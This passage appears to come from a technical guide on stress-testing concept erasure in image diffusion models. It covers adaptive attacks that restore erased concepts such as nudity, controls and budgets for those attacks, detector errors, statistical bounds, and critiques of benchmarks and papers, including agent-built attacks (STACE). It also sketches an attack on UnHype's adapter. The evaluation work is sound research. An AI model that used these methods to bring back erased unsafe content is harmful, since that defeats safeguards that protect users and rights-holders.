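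The tester could have spotted a problem without RECORD by comparing the attacks with the plain prompts. An attacker can always type the concept's name, so an attack that does worse than the name isn't working properly. On SPM, the name produced a church in 84.6% of cases, while UnlearnDiffAtk did so in 22.8%. Across the study's 30 combinations of method and concept, UnlearnDiffAtk did worse than the plain prompt in 16 and P4D in nine. RECORD did worse in three, two of them on Scissorhands models, so its low scores on those models are weak evidence of robustness.

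The same attack can also give very different results when different people run it. The paper that introduced UnlearnDiffAtk reported that the attack raised the success rate against ESD from 14% to 60% for the concept "church". Beerens and colleagues measured a fall from 20.2% to 4.8%. The models, settings and detectors may all have differed, but a tester who got the second result should have looked for a fault before drawing any conclusion about ESD.

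#### Run the attack where it should succeed

The simplest control is to run the attack on the original model. If an attack can't make unprotected Stable Diffusion draw a church, its failure on an erased model isn't evidence that the concept is gone. This control only works if the prompt doesn't name the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk, for example, puts its tokens in front of an existing prompt, and if that prompt contains "church", the original model will draw churches whether or not the tokens do anything. The tester can either use a neutral prompt or replace the original model with an erased model that others have already broken.

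This control is necessary but not enough. Ordinary Textual Inversion works well on the original model, so it would have passed, but it failed against the negative prompt because its search left that defence out. A second control catches this mistake. The tester runs the search once with the defence on and once with it off, using the same starting vector and random draws. If the two results are identical, the search has left the defence out.

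#### Raise the budget until success levels off

The tester should keep doubling the number of optimisation steps, measuring the success rate each time, until doubling no longer makes a clear difference. The tester should do the same for the numbers of restarts, candidates and seeds. If the success rate is still rising when the computing time runs out, the tester should report this, because the measured rate is then only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

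A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck. RECORD changes one token at a time, so it can stop at a string that no single change improves, even though a very different string would do better. Restarting from new random tokens is useful for this reason. For searches over finished embeddings, Beerens and colleagues report finding working vectors near any random starting point, so a search that fails from several starts may be faulty.

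#### Compare it with replayed prompts

As with classifiers, an attack with full access should do at least as well as one without it, including replaying a collection of prompts. If it does worse, the tester can start the search from the best replayed prompts.

An attack fitted to the method normally succeeds far more often than replayed prompts, so replaying prompts reveals little. In the TEA comparison, published prompts for nudity succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 1.38% of cases on average, while the token search that Xiang and colleagues ran on AdvUnlearn itself succeeded in 23.24%.

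#### Change the loss and read what it does

Concept Inversion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell each use a different kind of loss and can fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to try at least two.

The loss during the search helps to locate a problem. If it barely falls, the search is failing, and the tester should change the step size, the starting point or the optimiser. If it falls a long way but no church appears, the loss is a poor guide to success, probably because it leaves out part of the defence. This happens with ordinary Textual Inversion on a negative prompt. Robustness becomes a more likely explanation when several losses that each work on the controls fail on the erased model, and running more steps no longer helps.

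#### Keep a record of failures

For each attempt, the tester should record the idea behind it, the exact loss, the budget, the results on the controls and the reason for the next change. Pham and colleagues report that their ordinary search failed twice, but they give no success rates for those attempts, so readers can't tell how much the adapted loss improved on the ordinary one.

### Agents that design and run the tests

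This work takes time and skill, so automating it is attractive. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of the defences they examined. They were writing in 2020 about fixed programs. An agent built on a language model can read about a method, write new code and revise it after a failure, so their argument should be re-examined.

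Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, built such a system for image generators, called STACE. It works in rounds:

1. One agent proposes a test, using summaries of published papers and the results of earlier rounds.
2. A second agent criticises the proposal for lack of novelty, feasibility or detail, and the first revises it.
3. A third agent writes and runs the code, and tries to repair it if it crashes.
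4. A detector checks ten generated images for the concept. For nudity this is NudeNet, and for other concepts a vision-language model.
5. Another agent summarises the result for the next round.

Ten rounds give 100 images per concept. Xue and colleagues compared STACE with five other approaches on ten concepts, each erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a fairly light version of ESD. One approach was to ask GPT-5 for adversarial prompts. The others used alternative names for the concept, the probes from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Ring-A-Bell, and JailFuzzer, in which agents mutate prompts. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the concept. The third column shows the best result from the five other approaches for each concept.

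| | GPT-5 prompts | Best of the five | STACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 56 | 95 | 80 |
| Bird | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| Dog | 52 | 90 | 60 |
| Andy Warhol | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Van Gogh | 0 | 57 | 90 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Superman | 0 | 12 | 17 |
| Nudity | 7 | 84 | 67 |
| Violence | 2 | 69 | 20 |
| Average | 12.6 | 55.4 | 51.1 |

STACE did best on the three artists and the two characters, tied on birds, and did worse than at least one simpler approach on the other four concepts. For violence, four of the five approaches beat it.

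STACE's lead over Ring-A-Bell, its best single competitor, is smaller than the paper suggests. Xue and colleagues list Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9%, but the ten figures in their table average 48.9%. STACE averages 51.1%, so its lead is 2.2 percentage points rather than 5.2. They also report that STACE finds 4.3% more failures than the strongest baseline, a figure that may come from dividing 2.2 by 51.1.

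STACE is more clearly useful as an addition to a set of attacks. Running all five other approaches and keeping the best result for each concept gives the 55.4% in the table, but requires five times as many images. Adding STACE raises the average to 62.2%. Most of the gain comes from the artists, where the other approaches had missed a lot.

Xue and colleagues then varied the strength of the erasure. Here they counted a proposed test as successful if at least one of its ten images showed the concept.

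| | Tests that succeeded (of 100) | Tests that failed to run (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, 100 epochs | 69 | 16 |
| ESD, 200 epochs | 68 | 8 |
| ESD, 500 epochs | 39 | 29 |

Stronger erasure may not explain all of the fall from 68 to 39 successful tests, because 21 more tests failed to run at the strongest setting, and a test whose code crashes gives no information about the model. Among the tests that ran, the success rate fell from about 74% to 55%. These figures are rough, because four entries in the detailed results list more successful tests than tests that ran. With "dog" erased at the strongest setting, for example, the results list five successes out of ten tests, although only three ran.

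The result for SDXL, a larger model, has a similar problem. Only 32.5% of tests succeeded, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign that the concepts were more thoroughly erased. It could equally mean that the agents' tests suited SDXL less well, and the paper reports no control on SDXL before erasure. Xue and colleagues also say that STACE found failures everywhere except for Superman erased with MACE, but their table shows no successes for Mickey Mouse or Superman erased with UCE either, although all those tests ran.

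STACE adapts mainly to the results of its earlier tests. The name of the erasure method is an optional part of the task description, and the paper doesn't show an agent working out that a loss is missing a term, as Pham and colleagues did. The paper is therefore good evidence that agents can widen a search cheaply, at about 19 cents per successful test, but weak evidence that they can do the harder task of adapting an attack to the erasure method.

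*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that harder part on image classifiers by giving agents the paper and code for a defence and asking for adversarial examples that defeat it. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. Adding a published attack paper to the agent's instructions didn't help much. These results come from early 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without a library of earlier human work.

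The objection to automation has therefore weakened, but it still applies to negative results. If an agent finds a prompt that produces a church, the image counts against the erasure however the agent found the prompt, because anyone can check it. But if the agent finds nothing, someone still has to check that its code ran, that its loss included the defence, and that the same attack works on a model where it should.

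## Fourth step: measuring success, with controls and error margins

An attack suite can produce thousands of images. The tester uses a detector to count the images that show the concept, then divides that count by the number of attempts to get the attack success rate. This rate depends on the erased model, but also on the detector, the number of attempts per prompt and anything the attack itself adds to the images.

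### What the detector counts

Most papers on nudity use NudeNet, which looks for body parts and gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester chooses a threshold and a list of body parts that count. Papers choose differently, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Zou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45, as did *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026). *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) used 0.6 and nine labels, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone in sandals can count as nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) used 0.7 and only four labels. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 because of NudeNet's false alarms.

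According to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), NudeNet's developers reported 94.7% accuracy on 2,000 of their own test images. Its accuracy may be lower on generated images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that NudeNet and several other classifiers recognise unsafe photographs better than unsafe generated ones.

NudeNet's false alarms can outnumber its real detections. Farashah and colleagues ran adversarial prompts from the MMA-Diffusion benchmark on the original FLUX.1-dev. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model fine-tuned for safety ratings, rated only 11.50% of the same images unsafe for sexual content or nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own erased model. With NudeNet's threshold at 0.45, two attacks appeared to succeed in 19.5% and 30.5% of cases, but a stricter check found no successes.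 NudeNet had flagged blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets.

The stricter check asks LlavaGuard two yes-or-no questions about each image and scores how strongly each answer favors "yes". An image counts only if both scores are high enough and either the anatomy score is very high or NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.70. The evaluator is blind to which model or attack produced the image, which is good practice. But a rule with this many conditions will miss some real cases, so a result of zero should be reported with a measured miss rate. If two detectors disagree, that doesn't show which is right, because they may count different degrees of nudity.

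NudeNet can also miss a lot of nudity. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used NudeNet, a second classifier called Open-NSFW2, and five human annotators to check images from models with nudity erased. Each cell gives the percentage of images judged to show nudity.

| | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| UCE | 17.2 | 33.5 | 49.7 |
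| EAP | 9.9 | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 17.3 | 33.0 |
| ESD | 5.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 |

(EAP trains against damage to the concepts most sensitive to the erasure.) The classifiers scored 4,000 images per method and the annotators 2,000, so the columns don't cover exactly the same pictures. The methods rank in the same order in all three columns, but the rates differ greatly. Judged by the NudeNet column alone, ESD would seem more than four times as effective as the annotators found it. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe the human results as closely aligned with the automatic ones, which is true of the ranking but not of the rates. They also don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

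A tester can correct for a detector's errors if they are known. Let $s$ be the share of real cases that the detector catches, $f$ the share of clean images that it wrongly flags, and $q$ the rate it reports. The true rate $p$ is then

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of churches ($s$) and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures ($f$) will flag 7% of images when only about 2.4% contain churches. If it flags 5%, there may be no churches at all. The tester has to measure $s$ and $f$ on images from the erased model under the same attack, because the model may replace churches with barns or castles, which confuse the detector more than ordinary pictures do. To measure these rates, people label a few hundred of the images without knowing where they came from.

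Detectors for other concepts have had less scrutiny, but their rules vary too. For objects, the usual test is whether a ResNet-50 classifier ranks the right class first. For an artist's style, Zou and colleagues required the artist to rank first, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* accepted any rank in the top ten. The same pictures will yield more successes under the top-ten rule. Zou's group used a classifier from *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Liu's group trained their own detector on real and generated images because they considered the existing ones unreliable.

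Vision-language models can answer questions such as "Is there a church in this picture?", so they are useful for concepts that have no ready-made classifier. Their answers also need checking. In one comparison in *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe images and missed 14.4% of unsafe ones. Newer models may do better, but a tester can't assume that for a particular concept.

Testers should also score the images with a detector that the developer didn't use in training. Otherwise, training may have led the generator to produce pictures that the detector misses. For this reason, Komaei Koma and colleagues trained with NudeNet and tested with Open-NSFW2.

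### The cassette player and the missing baseline

In the tests by Pham and colleagues, the original Stable Diffusion drew a recognisable cassette player in only 6.4% of images (32 of 500) when prompted with the object's name. A learned word vector made an ESD model draw one in 6.2% (31 of 500). The attack therefore restored nearly all of the original model's ability to draw the object, though 6.2% would look like a successful erasure without the original model's score for comparison.

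The baseline may be low because Stable Diffusion draws cassette players badly or because the classifier labels them as something else. ImageNet, the data set behind the classifier, has separate classes for "cassette", "cassette player" and "tape player", and only one can rank first. The celebrity detector's 90.9% on the original model is ambiguous in the same way, because a miss can mean a poor likeness or a poor detector.

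One way to take the baseline into account is to compute the share of the lost ability that the attack brings back:

$$R=\frac{a-e}{o-e}$$

Here $o$ is the original model's score, $e$ the erased model's score on plain prompts and $a$ its score under attack. For ESD, $R$ is 97% on the cassette player and 110% on the church, where the learned vector produced recognisable churches more often than the word did in the original model. The measure becomes unstable when $o$ is low. Forget-Me-Not scores 8.8% on the cassette player under attack, which gives an $R$ of 139%, but that is only 12 images more than the original model's score. If the original model rarely produces images of a concept that the detector recognises, it is better to drop the concept, or at least to leave it out of the average.

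The baseline also has to come from the same experiment. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* lists 15.6% for the cassette player on the original model, more than double the figure from Pham and colleagues. A different prompt, sampler or classifier version could explain a gap that large. The paper's baselines for church, parachute and French horn are identical to those in the original ESD paper, which suggests they were copied from earlier work. A tester who borrows a baseline can't separate the effect of the erasure from the effects of differences in setup.

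### One seed or many

Many benchmarks fix one seed per prompt so that others can repeat the test, although another seed may give a different result. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured the variation that testing a single seed misses.

They used a paired design, running the same 200 prompts from the nudity part of the Six-CD benchmark first with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds each. This gave 200 and 4,000 images per method, and differences between the two tests can't come from the choice of prompts. They then set aside the prompts that had failed with the fixed seed and counted how often the remaining, apparently safe prompts failed with other seeds. An image counted as a failure if Open-NSFW2 scored it above 0.5.

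| | Failures with the fixed seed (of 200) | Failures with 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Failure rate of apparently safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 169 (84.5%) | 3,408 (85.2%) | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 152 (76.0%) | 3,245 (81.1%) | 55% |
| UCE | 71 (35.5%) | 1,339 (33.5%) | 25% |
| Receler | 39 (19.5%) | 693 (17.3%) | 12% |
| ESD | 28 (14.0%) | 510 (12.8%) | 7% |
| SalUn | 4 (2.0%) | 88 (2.2%) | 1% |

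The percentages in the first two columns are close for most methods, so a fixed seed gave a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate per image. But it was a poor test of whether an individual prompt would fail with other seeds. Receler passed on 161 prompts with the fixed seed, yet 12% of the images generated from those prompts with other seeds failed.

The paper's headline figure, that nudity reappears in up to 55% of images from apparently safe prompts, comes from tests of Forget-Me-Not, a method that had hardly erased anything. The figures for ESD and Receler are more informative about methods that work at least partly.

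The number of seeds matters most when someone can try again. If each image fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In the same paper, prompts from Ring-A-Bell succeeded against Receler 1.38% of the time, or in about 55 of 4,000 images. For 20 attempts per prompt, the formula gives 24%, so a user who tried that many times could expect about one prompt in four to work at least once.

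The true share of prompts that failed at least once could be higher or lower than 24%, because the paper doesn't report how the 55 images were spread over the 200 prompts. If each came from a different prompt, the share is 27.5%. If they came from as few prompts as possible, it is only 1.5%, or three prompts. Some prompts are more dangerous than others, which tends to push the share below 24%. A tester can avoid this guesswork by publishing the share of images that failed, the share of prompts that failed at least once, and $k$. Chin and colleagues' rule for Prompting4Debugging counted a prompt if any of three images qualified, so it gives a prompt-level rate that shouldn't be listed beside per-image rates in a table.

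### How much a low count proves

Suppose an attack fails on all 95 of its test prompts, the number of Ring-A-Bell prompts that Xiang and colleagues reused. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no success would be $(1-p)^{95}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/95}\approx 3.1\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do in one's head. Turning the calculation round shows how large a test has to be:

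| Result | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 95 | 3.1% |
| 2 of 95 | 6.5% |
| 6 of 200 | 5.8% |
| 0 of 299 | 1.0% |
| 0 of 2,995 | 0.1% |

The second row is AdvUnlearn's result in the test by Xiang and colleagues, reported as 2.11%, though 95 prompts are too few to justify two decimal places. The third row is the invented result from the bounded claim about churches in the first step. A developer with that result could say that the attack suite succeeds in fewer than 6% of such cases, but not that it succeeds in at most 3%.

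For rates that are not close to zero, an ordinary two-sided interval is more useful. Zou and colleagues' attack on AdvUnlearn brought back parachutes in 57.77% of cases (26 of 45), with a 95% interval from about 43% to 71%. The attack clearly works, but a second attack that scored 50% on another 45 cases would not be clearly worse.

These formulas treat every case as an independent draw, and 20 images from one prompt are not independent. The figures for ESD in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* show how much this matters. The 172 prompts that passed with the fixed seed failed in about 7% of their 3,440 later images, or roughly 240. If both counts use the same 20 seeds, the other 270 failures came from only 28 prompts, which failed nearly half the time. Statisticians adjust for such clusters with

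$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $k$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between images from the same prompt, here about 0.4. The 4,000 images then carry as much information as about 465 independent ones. The margin of error on ESD's 12.75% is about 3 percentage points, while the naive calculation gives 1. The paper's own margin for the ESD count is ±10 images, but this describes the variation between ten runs and doesn't cover the choice of prompts. The simplest remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their images, when computing the interval. It also follows that a tester with a fixed computing budget usually learns more about the average rate from new prompts than from more seeds per prompt.

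An interval covers only the attacks that the tester ran. A bound of 3.1% applies to prompts drawn the same way as the 95 tested, at the same budget, and a stronger search could exceed it.

### Combining the attacks

As Carlini and colleagues recommended for classifiers, the tester should combine the attacks case by case. The worst-case success rate counts a test case as a success if any attack in the suite succeeds on it. If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on case $x$ and 0 otherwise, the rate is

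$$w=\operatorname*{mean}_x\;\max_a\;s_a(x)$$

Suppose three attacks succeed on 20%, 15% and 10% of cases. The worst-case rate, meaning the share of cases where at least one attack succeeds, depends on how much their successes overlap. It is 20% if the two weaker attacks succeed only where the strongest one does, 38.8% if the attacks succeed independently, and 45% if no two attacks succeed on the same case. A paper that reports only the three averages and gives 20% as the worst-case rate may be understating it by more than half. To prevent this, the tester has to run every attack on the same cases and publish the result for each case.

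Taking the maximum can overstate the success rate, because a single false positive from the detector makes the whole case count as a success. Three attacks with ten seeds each give 30 images per case. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of images, independently of each other, it will report at least one success in 45% of cases even when the model never draws a church. A person should therefore check every case that the detector counts as a success, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the detector missed. Checking every reported success is manageable when they are rare.

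Adding attacks or seeds can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it. So two erasure methods are comparable on this measure only if both faced the same suite with the same number of seeds, and the tester checked the budgets as in the third step.

### Attacks that may supply the concept themselves

To find out how much of the concept comes from a learned vector or a reference picture, the tester can run the same attack on a model that never learned the concept. If that model also produces churches, the attack is at least partly supplying them.

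Pham and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind for their vector search. In the first, they tried to recover four film characters with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also checked LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, for images similar to each character. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, while Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 appeared rarely or not at all. The vector search worked significantly worse for the second pair. This natural experiment has only four cases, and the characters differ in other ways. A model trained on ordinary Spider-Man pictures has also learned most of the visual features of Spiderman 2099, so that character isn't a clean example of something the model never learned.

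The second experiment, with the two handwritten-digit models, is better controlled because the models differed only in whether their training pictures included zeros. But Pham's group presents both experiments only as sample pictures. An attack that does worse on a model trained without the concept may still sometimes succeed, and without a success rate nobody can subtract the attack's own contribution from the results on erased models.

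That contribution may partly explain why their attacked models produced more nudity than the original (170.93 detections against 99.75). The vector may have carried over something from the 382 pictures used in the search, in addition to the effect of the extra word in the prompts. Comparing the attacked models with the original can't separate the two effects.

Suppose an attack produces churches in 60% of images from an erased model and 15% of images from a model trained without any images of churches (both figures are invented). The attack's input alone then doesn't explain most of the 60%, and the obvious explanation is that the erased model still contains knowledge of churches. For a fair comparison, both models must generate other things about equally well, and the attack must use the same pictures, budget and detector on each.

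A model that never learned the concept is hard to get. Training a small one without a chosen class is practical, but it may not represent a system the size of Stable Diffusion. Choosing an object that first appeared after the training data was collected requires no new model, but it tests the attack on a different concept from the erased one. A large model with filtered training data would be more realistic if the filter worked. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the obvious candidate for nudity, but its results on the I2P prompts show that it had learned the concept despite the filtering.

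The control matters most for attacks that include a picture. REFORGE, the attack by Zou and colleagues, adjusts its sketch of the reference picture to reduce

$$\frac1n\,\|z_{\text{ref}}-z_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $z_{\text{adv}}$ are the latents of the reference picture and of the adjusted sketch. This loss reaches zero when the two latents are the same. In other words, a perfect search would hand the erased model the latent of a finished picture of a parachute. The actual search stops earlier and concentrates on selected regions, but each step puts more of the parachute into the input. A model that only tidies up what it receives could then return a parachute without knowing what one is.

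A tester should therefore give the unmodified reference picture, the sketch and the optimised picture to three models: the original, the erased one and one that never learned about parachutes. If the erased model and the one that never learned about parachutes return them equally often, REFORGE's 57.77% against AdvUnlearn is not evidence that the knowledge survived in the weights. It would still refute a claim that users who can upload pictures can't obtain parachutes, unless the claim excludes pictures that already contain one. The same control would help interpret results from inpainting, RECALL and the searches for starting noise, which all begin with a picture of the concept.

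### When damage looks like robustness

A model that produces only grey noise would pass every test so far. To rule this out, the table of attack results should also include retention scores, which measure how well the model still draws unrelated concepts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports that a learned vector recovered the erased object in only 0.6% of images from the gradient-ascent models, but those models drew unrelated concepts correctly in 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

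General damage can't fully explain this resistance. If gradient ascent had just made the model worse at everything, a successful attack should still have produced the object far more than 0.6% of the time. But the damage may be concentrated around the erased concept, and if so, an average over unrelated concepts will understate it.

To check whether the model's resistance is specific to the erased concept, the tester can run the same attack on a related concept that the developer wasn't asked to remove. On a model with "church" erased, for example, the tester can learn a vector for castles. If the search recovers castles easily but not churches, the resistance is specific to churches. If it recovers neither, the model may have lost the ability to draw large stone buildings, or the erasure may have made this kind of search fail in general. The original model's score on the same search provides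 a baseline.

General quality scores are too coarse for this purpose. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, EAP had a better FID than the original model (16.70 against 17.83, where lower is better), but this is weak evidence that erasing nudity improved the model. The scores do show severe damage. SalUn had by far the fewest failures of the published methods, but it also had the worst FID, at 22.97, and the worst match between prompts and images.

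Komaei Koma and colleagues measured that match on prompts close to the erased concept, but removed the explicit words, so "a nude person" became "a person". This is a harder test than using random captions, because erasing a concept is most likely to harm related ones. For churches, the equivalent would be prompts for town squares, towers and weddings.

A model may also still draw every object but have trouble combining them. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), by several of the same researchers, examines this damage, which it calls compositional degradation. It checks whether the objects are still recognisable, whether the composition is coherent and whether the image still matches the prompt's meaning. It also controls for random sampling noise, so that differences between images reflect the erasure rather than chance. Single-object tests such as "a photo of a parachute" can't reveal this damage,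 because a model could score well on all nine remaining Imagenette classes and still be unable to put a dog beside a petrol pump. Saha and colleagues found the same problem with colours, which move to the wrong object more often after erasure.

Robustness can improve without a loss of retention. Komaei Koma and colleagues propose a training procedure that draws 20 candidate starting noises at each step, scores the resulting images with NudeNet and trains on the four that show the concept most clearly. Applied to Receler, the procedure lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity from 19.14% to 11.88%. FID also improved, from 18.66 to 17.27, and images matched their prompts slightly better, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the lower success rate. The annotators still found nudity in 21.8% of the improved model's images, down from 33.0%, while Open-NSFW2 flagged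 8.2%, down from 17.3%.

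## Judging a published claim: benchmarks and papers of 2025 and 2026

Most readers of a new paper on concept erasure can't rerun its tests, so they have to judge from its tables what the results support. Many of these tables rely on shared benchmarks or on attacks that the benchmarks also use.

### What the common benchmarks measure

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing scenes). It leaves out ordinary objects because Moon's group think removing something as general as a car is unrealistic. HUB measures six things: removal together with image quality, the match between images and prompts, damage to related concepts, robustness to prompts in other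 languages, robustness to attack, and the computation required.

Each concept has about 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote 10,000 of them, another 5,000 are translations into five languages, and the attack Ring-A-Bell supplied the last 1,000.

Translated prompts can reveal a concept that English prompts miss. After Ablating Concepts had erased a celebrity, English prompts still produced that person in 2.2% of images on average, but translated prompts did so in 12.8%. For Taylor Swift, translated prompts did so in 44.4%. Tests of related concepts can show whether the erasure damaged them too. After Receler had erased Pikachu, the prompt "a photo of banana" produced a banana in one image out of ten, compared with eight out of ten for the original model.

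The attack test is much weaker. Ring-A-Bell doesn't use the erased model, so HUB tests every method with the same attack prompts. The table shows the percentage of images that a detector flagged. The first column averages the three unsafe concepts over five runs with different seeds and includes the standard deviation. The other two columns cover only nudity.

| | All unsafe content, under attack | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, under attack |
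|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 51.5 | 62.3 |
| UCE | 77.6 ± 0.6 | 51.4 | 62.9 |
| ESD | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Receler | 36.5 ± 1.4 | 16.3 | 20.6 |
| MACE | 35.8 ± 0.5 | 39.9 | 22.1 |

The small deviations show that new seeds hardly change the averages, but they don't account for the choice of attack or the detector's errors. The detector, Q16, flags inappropriate content in general, so the nudity columns can include images flagged for something other than nudity.

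For MACE, the attack prompts succeeded less often than ordinary ones, so 22.1% can't be its worst case. The same problem affects most of the benchmark. On the original model, ordinary prompts produced the celebrities in 62.8% of images and attack prompts in only 43.7%. The attack prompts produced Taylor Swift in 6.1% of images and the character Buzz Lightyear in 4.2%. Because the attack usually fails even on an unprotected model, its success rate of under 5% against the seven erasure methods doesn't support Moon and colleagues' conclusion that all seven are robust for celebrities.

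The second benchmark, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), is a software library that combines twelve erasure methods and nine metrics for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a public leaderboard for nudity. Three of the metrics are the success rates of the attacks Ring-A-Bell, Prompting4Debugging (P4D) and MMA-Diffusion. The library records every setting and uses a fixed version of each method, which should remove many accidental differences between papers.

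Every method in the library must provide a function that takes prompts and returns images. This makes methods easy to add, but the interface doesn't accept a learned vector, a picture or chosen starting noise. The library can also save attack prompts to disk to avoid repeating a compute-heavy search. P4D needs a new search for each erased model, and the paper doesn't state that the library runs one. If a tester reuses P4D's saved prompts on a second model, they are replaying an attack found for the first.

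| | HUB | eval-unlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | English and five other languages | I2P and prompts the user supplies |
| Tokens found without the erased model | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion |
| Tokens found on the erased model | None | P4D, if the search is new for each model |
| Learned vectors, pictures, starting noise | None | None |
| Fine-tuning | None | None |

M-ErasureBench covers learned vectors and inverted latents, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for its tests as well.

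Developers can also fit their methods to a leaderboard with fixed attacks without cheating. If they try several training settings and publish the one with the best score, the winning model may be no better against any other attack. Average rankings can mislead too. UCE has the best average rank in HUB because it does so little damage to other images, although it ranks sixth of seven both for removing the concept and for resisting the attack.

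One remedy is to rerun the searches on every submitted model and add new attacks regularly. Another is to list the result of the strongest known attack beside the standard result, as RobustBench does for image classifiers, so that anyone who breaks a method can lower its score.

### UnHype: was the adapter part of the attack?

*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest attack success rates published so far. In its tests of nudity erasure, which used 95 adversarial prompts per attack, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on none of the prompts and Ring-A-Bell on one (1.05%).

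UnHype uses a hypernetwork, a small network that produces weights for another network. It reads the CLIP embedding of the prompt and generates an adapter, a small change to the cross-attention layers. For a prompt about an erased concept, the adapter should steer the image elsewhere. For any other prompt, it should be close to zero. On Stable Diffusion, the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\theta^*+H(c)}(z_t,c,t)-w\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)$$

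where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $H(c)$ for the adapter generated from the prompt embedding $c$, and $w$ for the guidance strength. The prediction for the empty prompt $\varnothing$ uses the original weights alone.

A prompt search on this model has an unusual difficulty. Each time the search changes a token, the hypernetwork generates a different adapter, so the search has to minimise

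$$\min_p\;\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*+H(p)}(z_t,p,t)\big\|^2$$

and compute gradients through $H$ as well as through the denoising network. If the tester keeps the adapter fixed during the search, or leaves it out, the search attacks a different model from the one that produces the final images. The main text doesn't specify how the attack handled the adapter. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether the 0% comes from an adaptive attack or from prompts fitted to something else.

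Wójcik and colleagues attribute the result to the hypernetwork's input, a single summary vector for the whole prompt, which small changes to the tokens barely affect. This is plausible, but it also suggests an attack. The cross-attention layers use a separate vector for every token, so an attacker could look for a prompt whose summary vector seems harmless while its token vectors still describe the concept. Adding a penalty on the size of $H(p)$ to the attacker's loss would steer the search toward such prompts.

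Even if the attack did include the adapter, 95 prompts leave some uncertainty. The usual 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 3.1% if no prompts succeed and 4.9% if one does. STEREO's 4.21% in the same table is four successes in 95. If the two methods were equally robust, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

The other methods' scores also come from an earlier paper rather than new tests. AdvUnlearn's 3.40% must be based on a different number of cases, because no whole number of successes out of 95 gives that percentage. ESD and UCE are different models but have the same FID (14.49) and CLIP score (31.32), which looks like a copying error.

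Relying on scores copied from other papers is risky because results for the same attack vary so much between papers. The table below gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate, in per cent, for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column comes from the paper on HiRM, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026).

| | Xiang and colleagues | UnHype paper | HiRM paper |
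|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05 | 43.15 | 74.65 |
| UCE | 78.87 | 70.52 | 35.21 |
| RECE | 63.38 | 53.08 | 21.83 |
| MACE | – | 41.93 | 41.03 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24 | 3.40 | – |
| STEREO | 25.35 | 4.21 | – |

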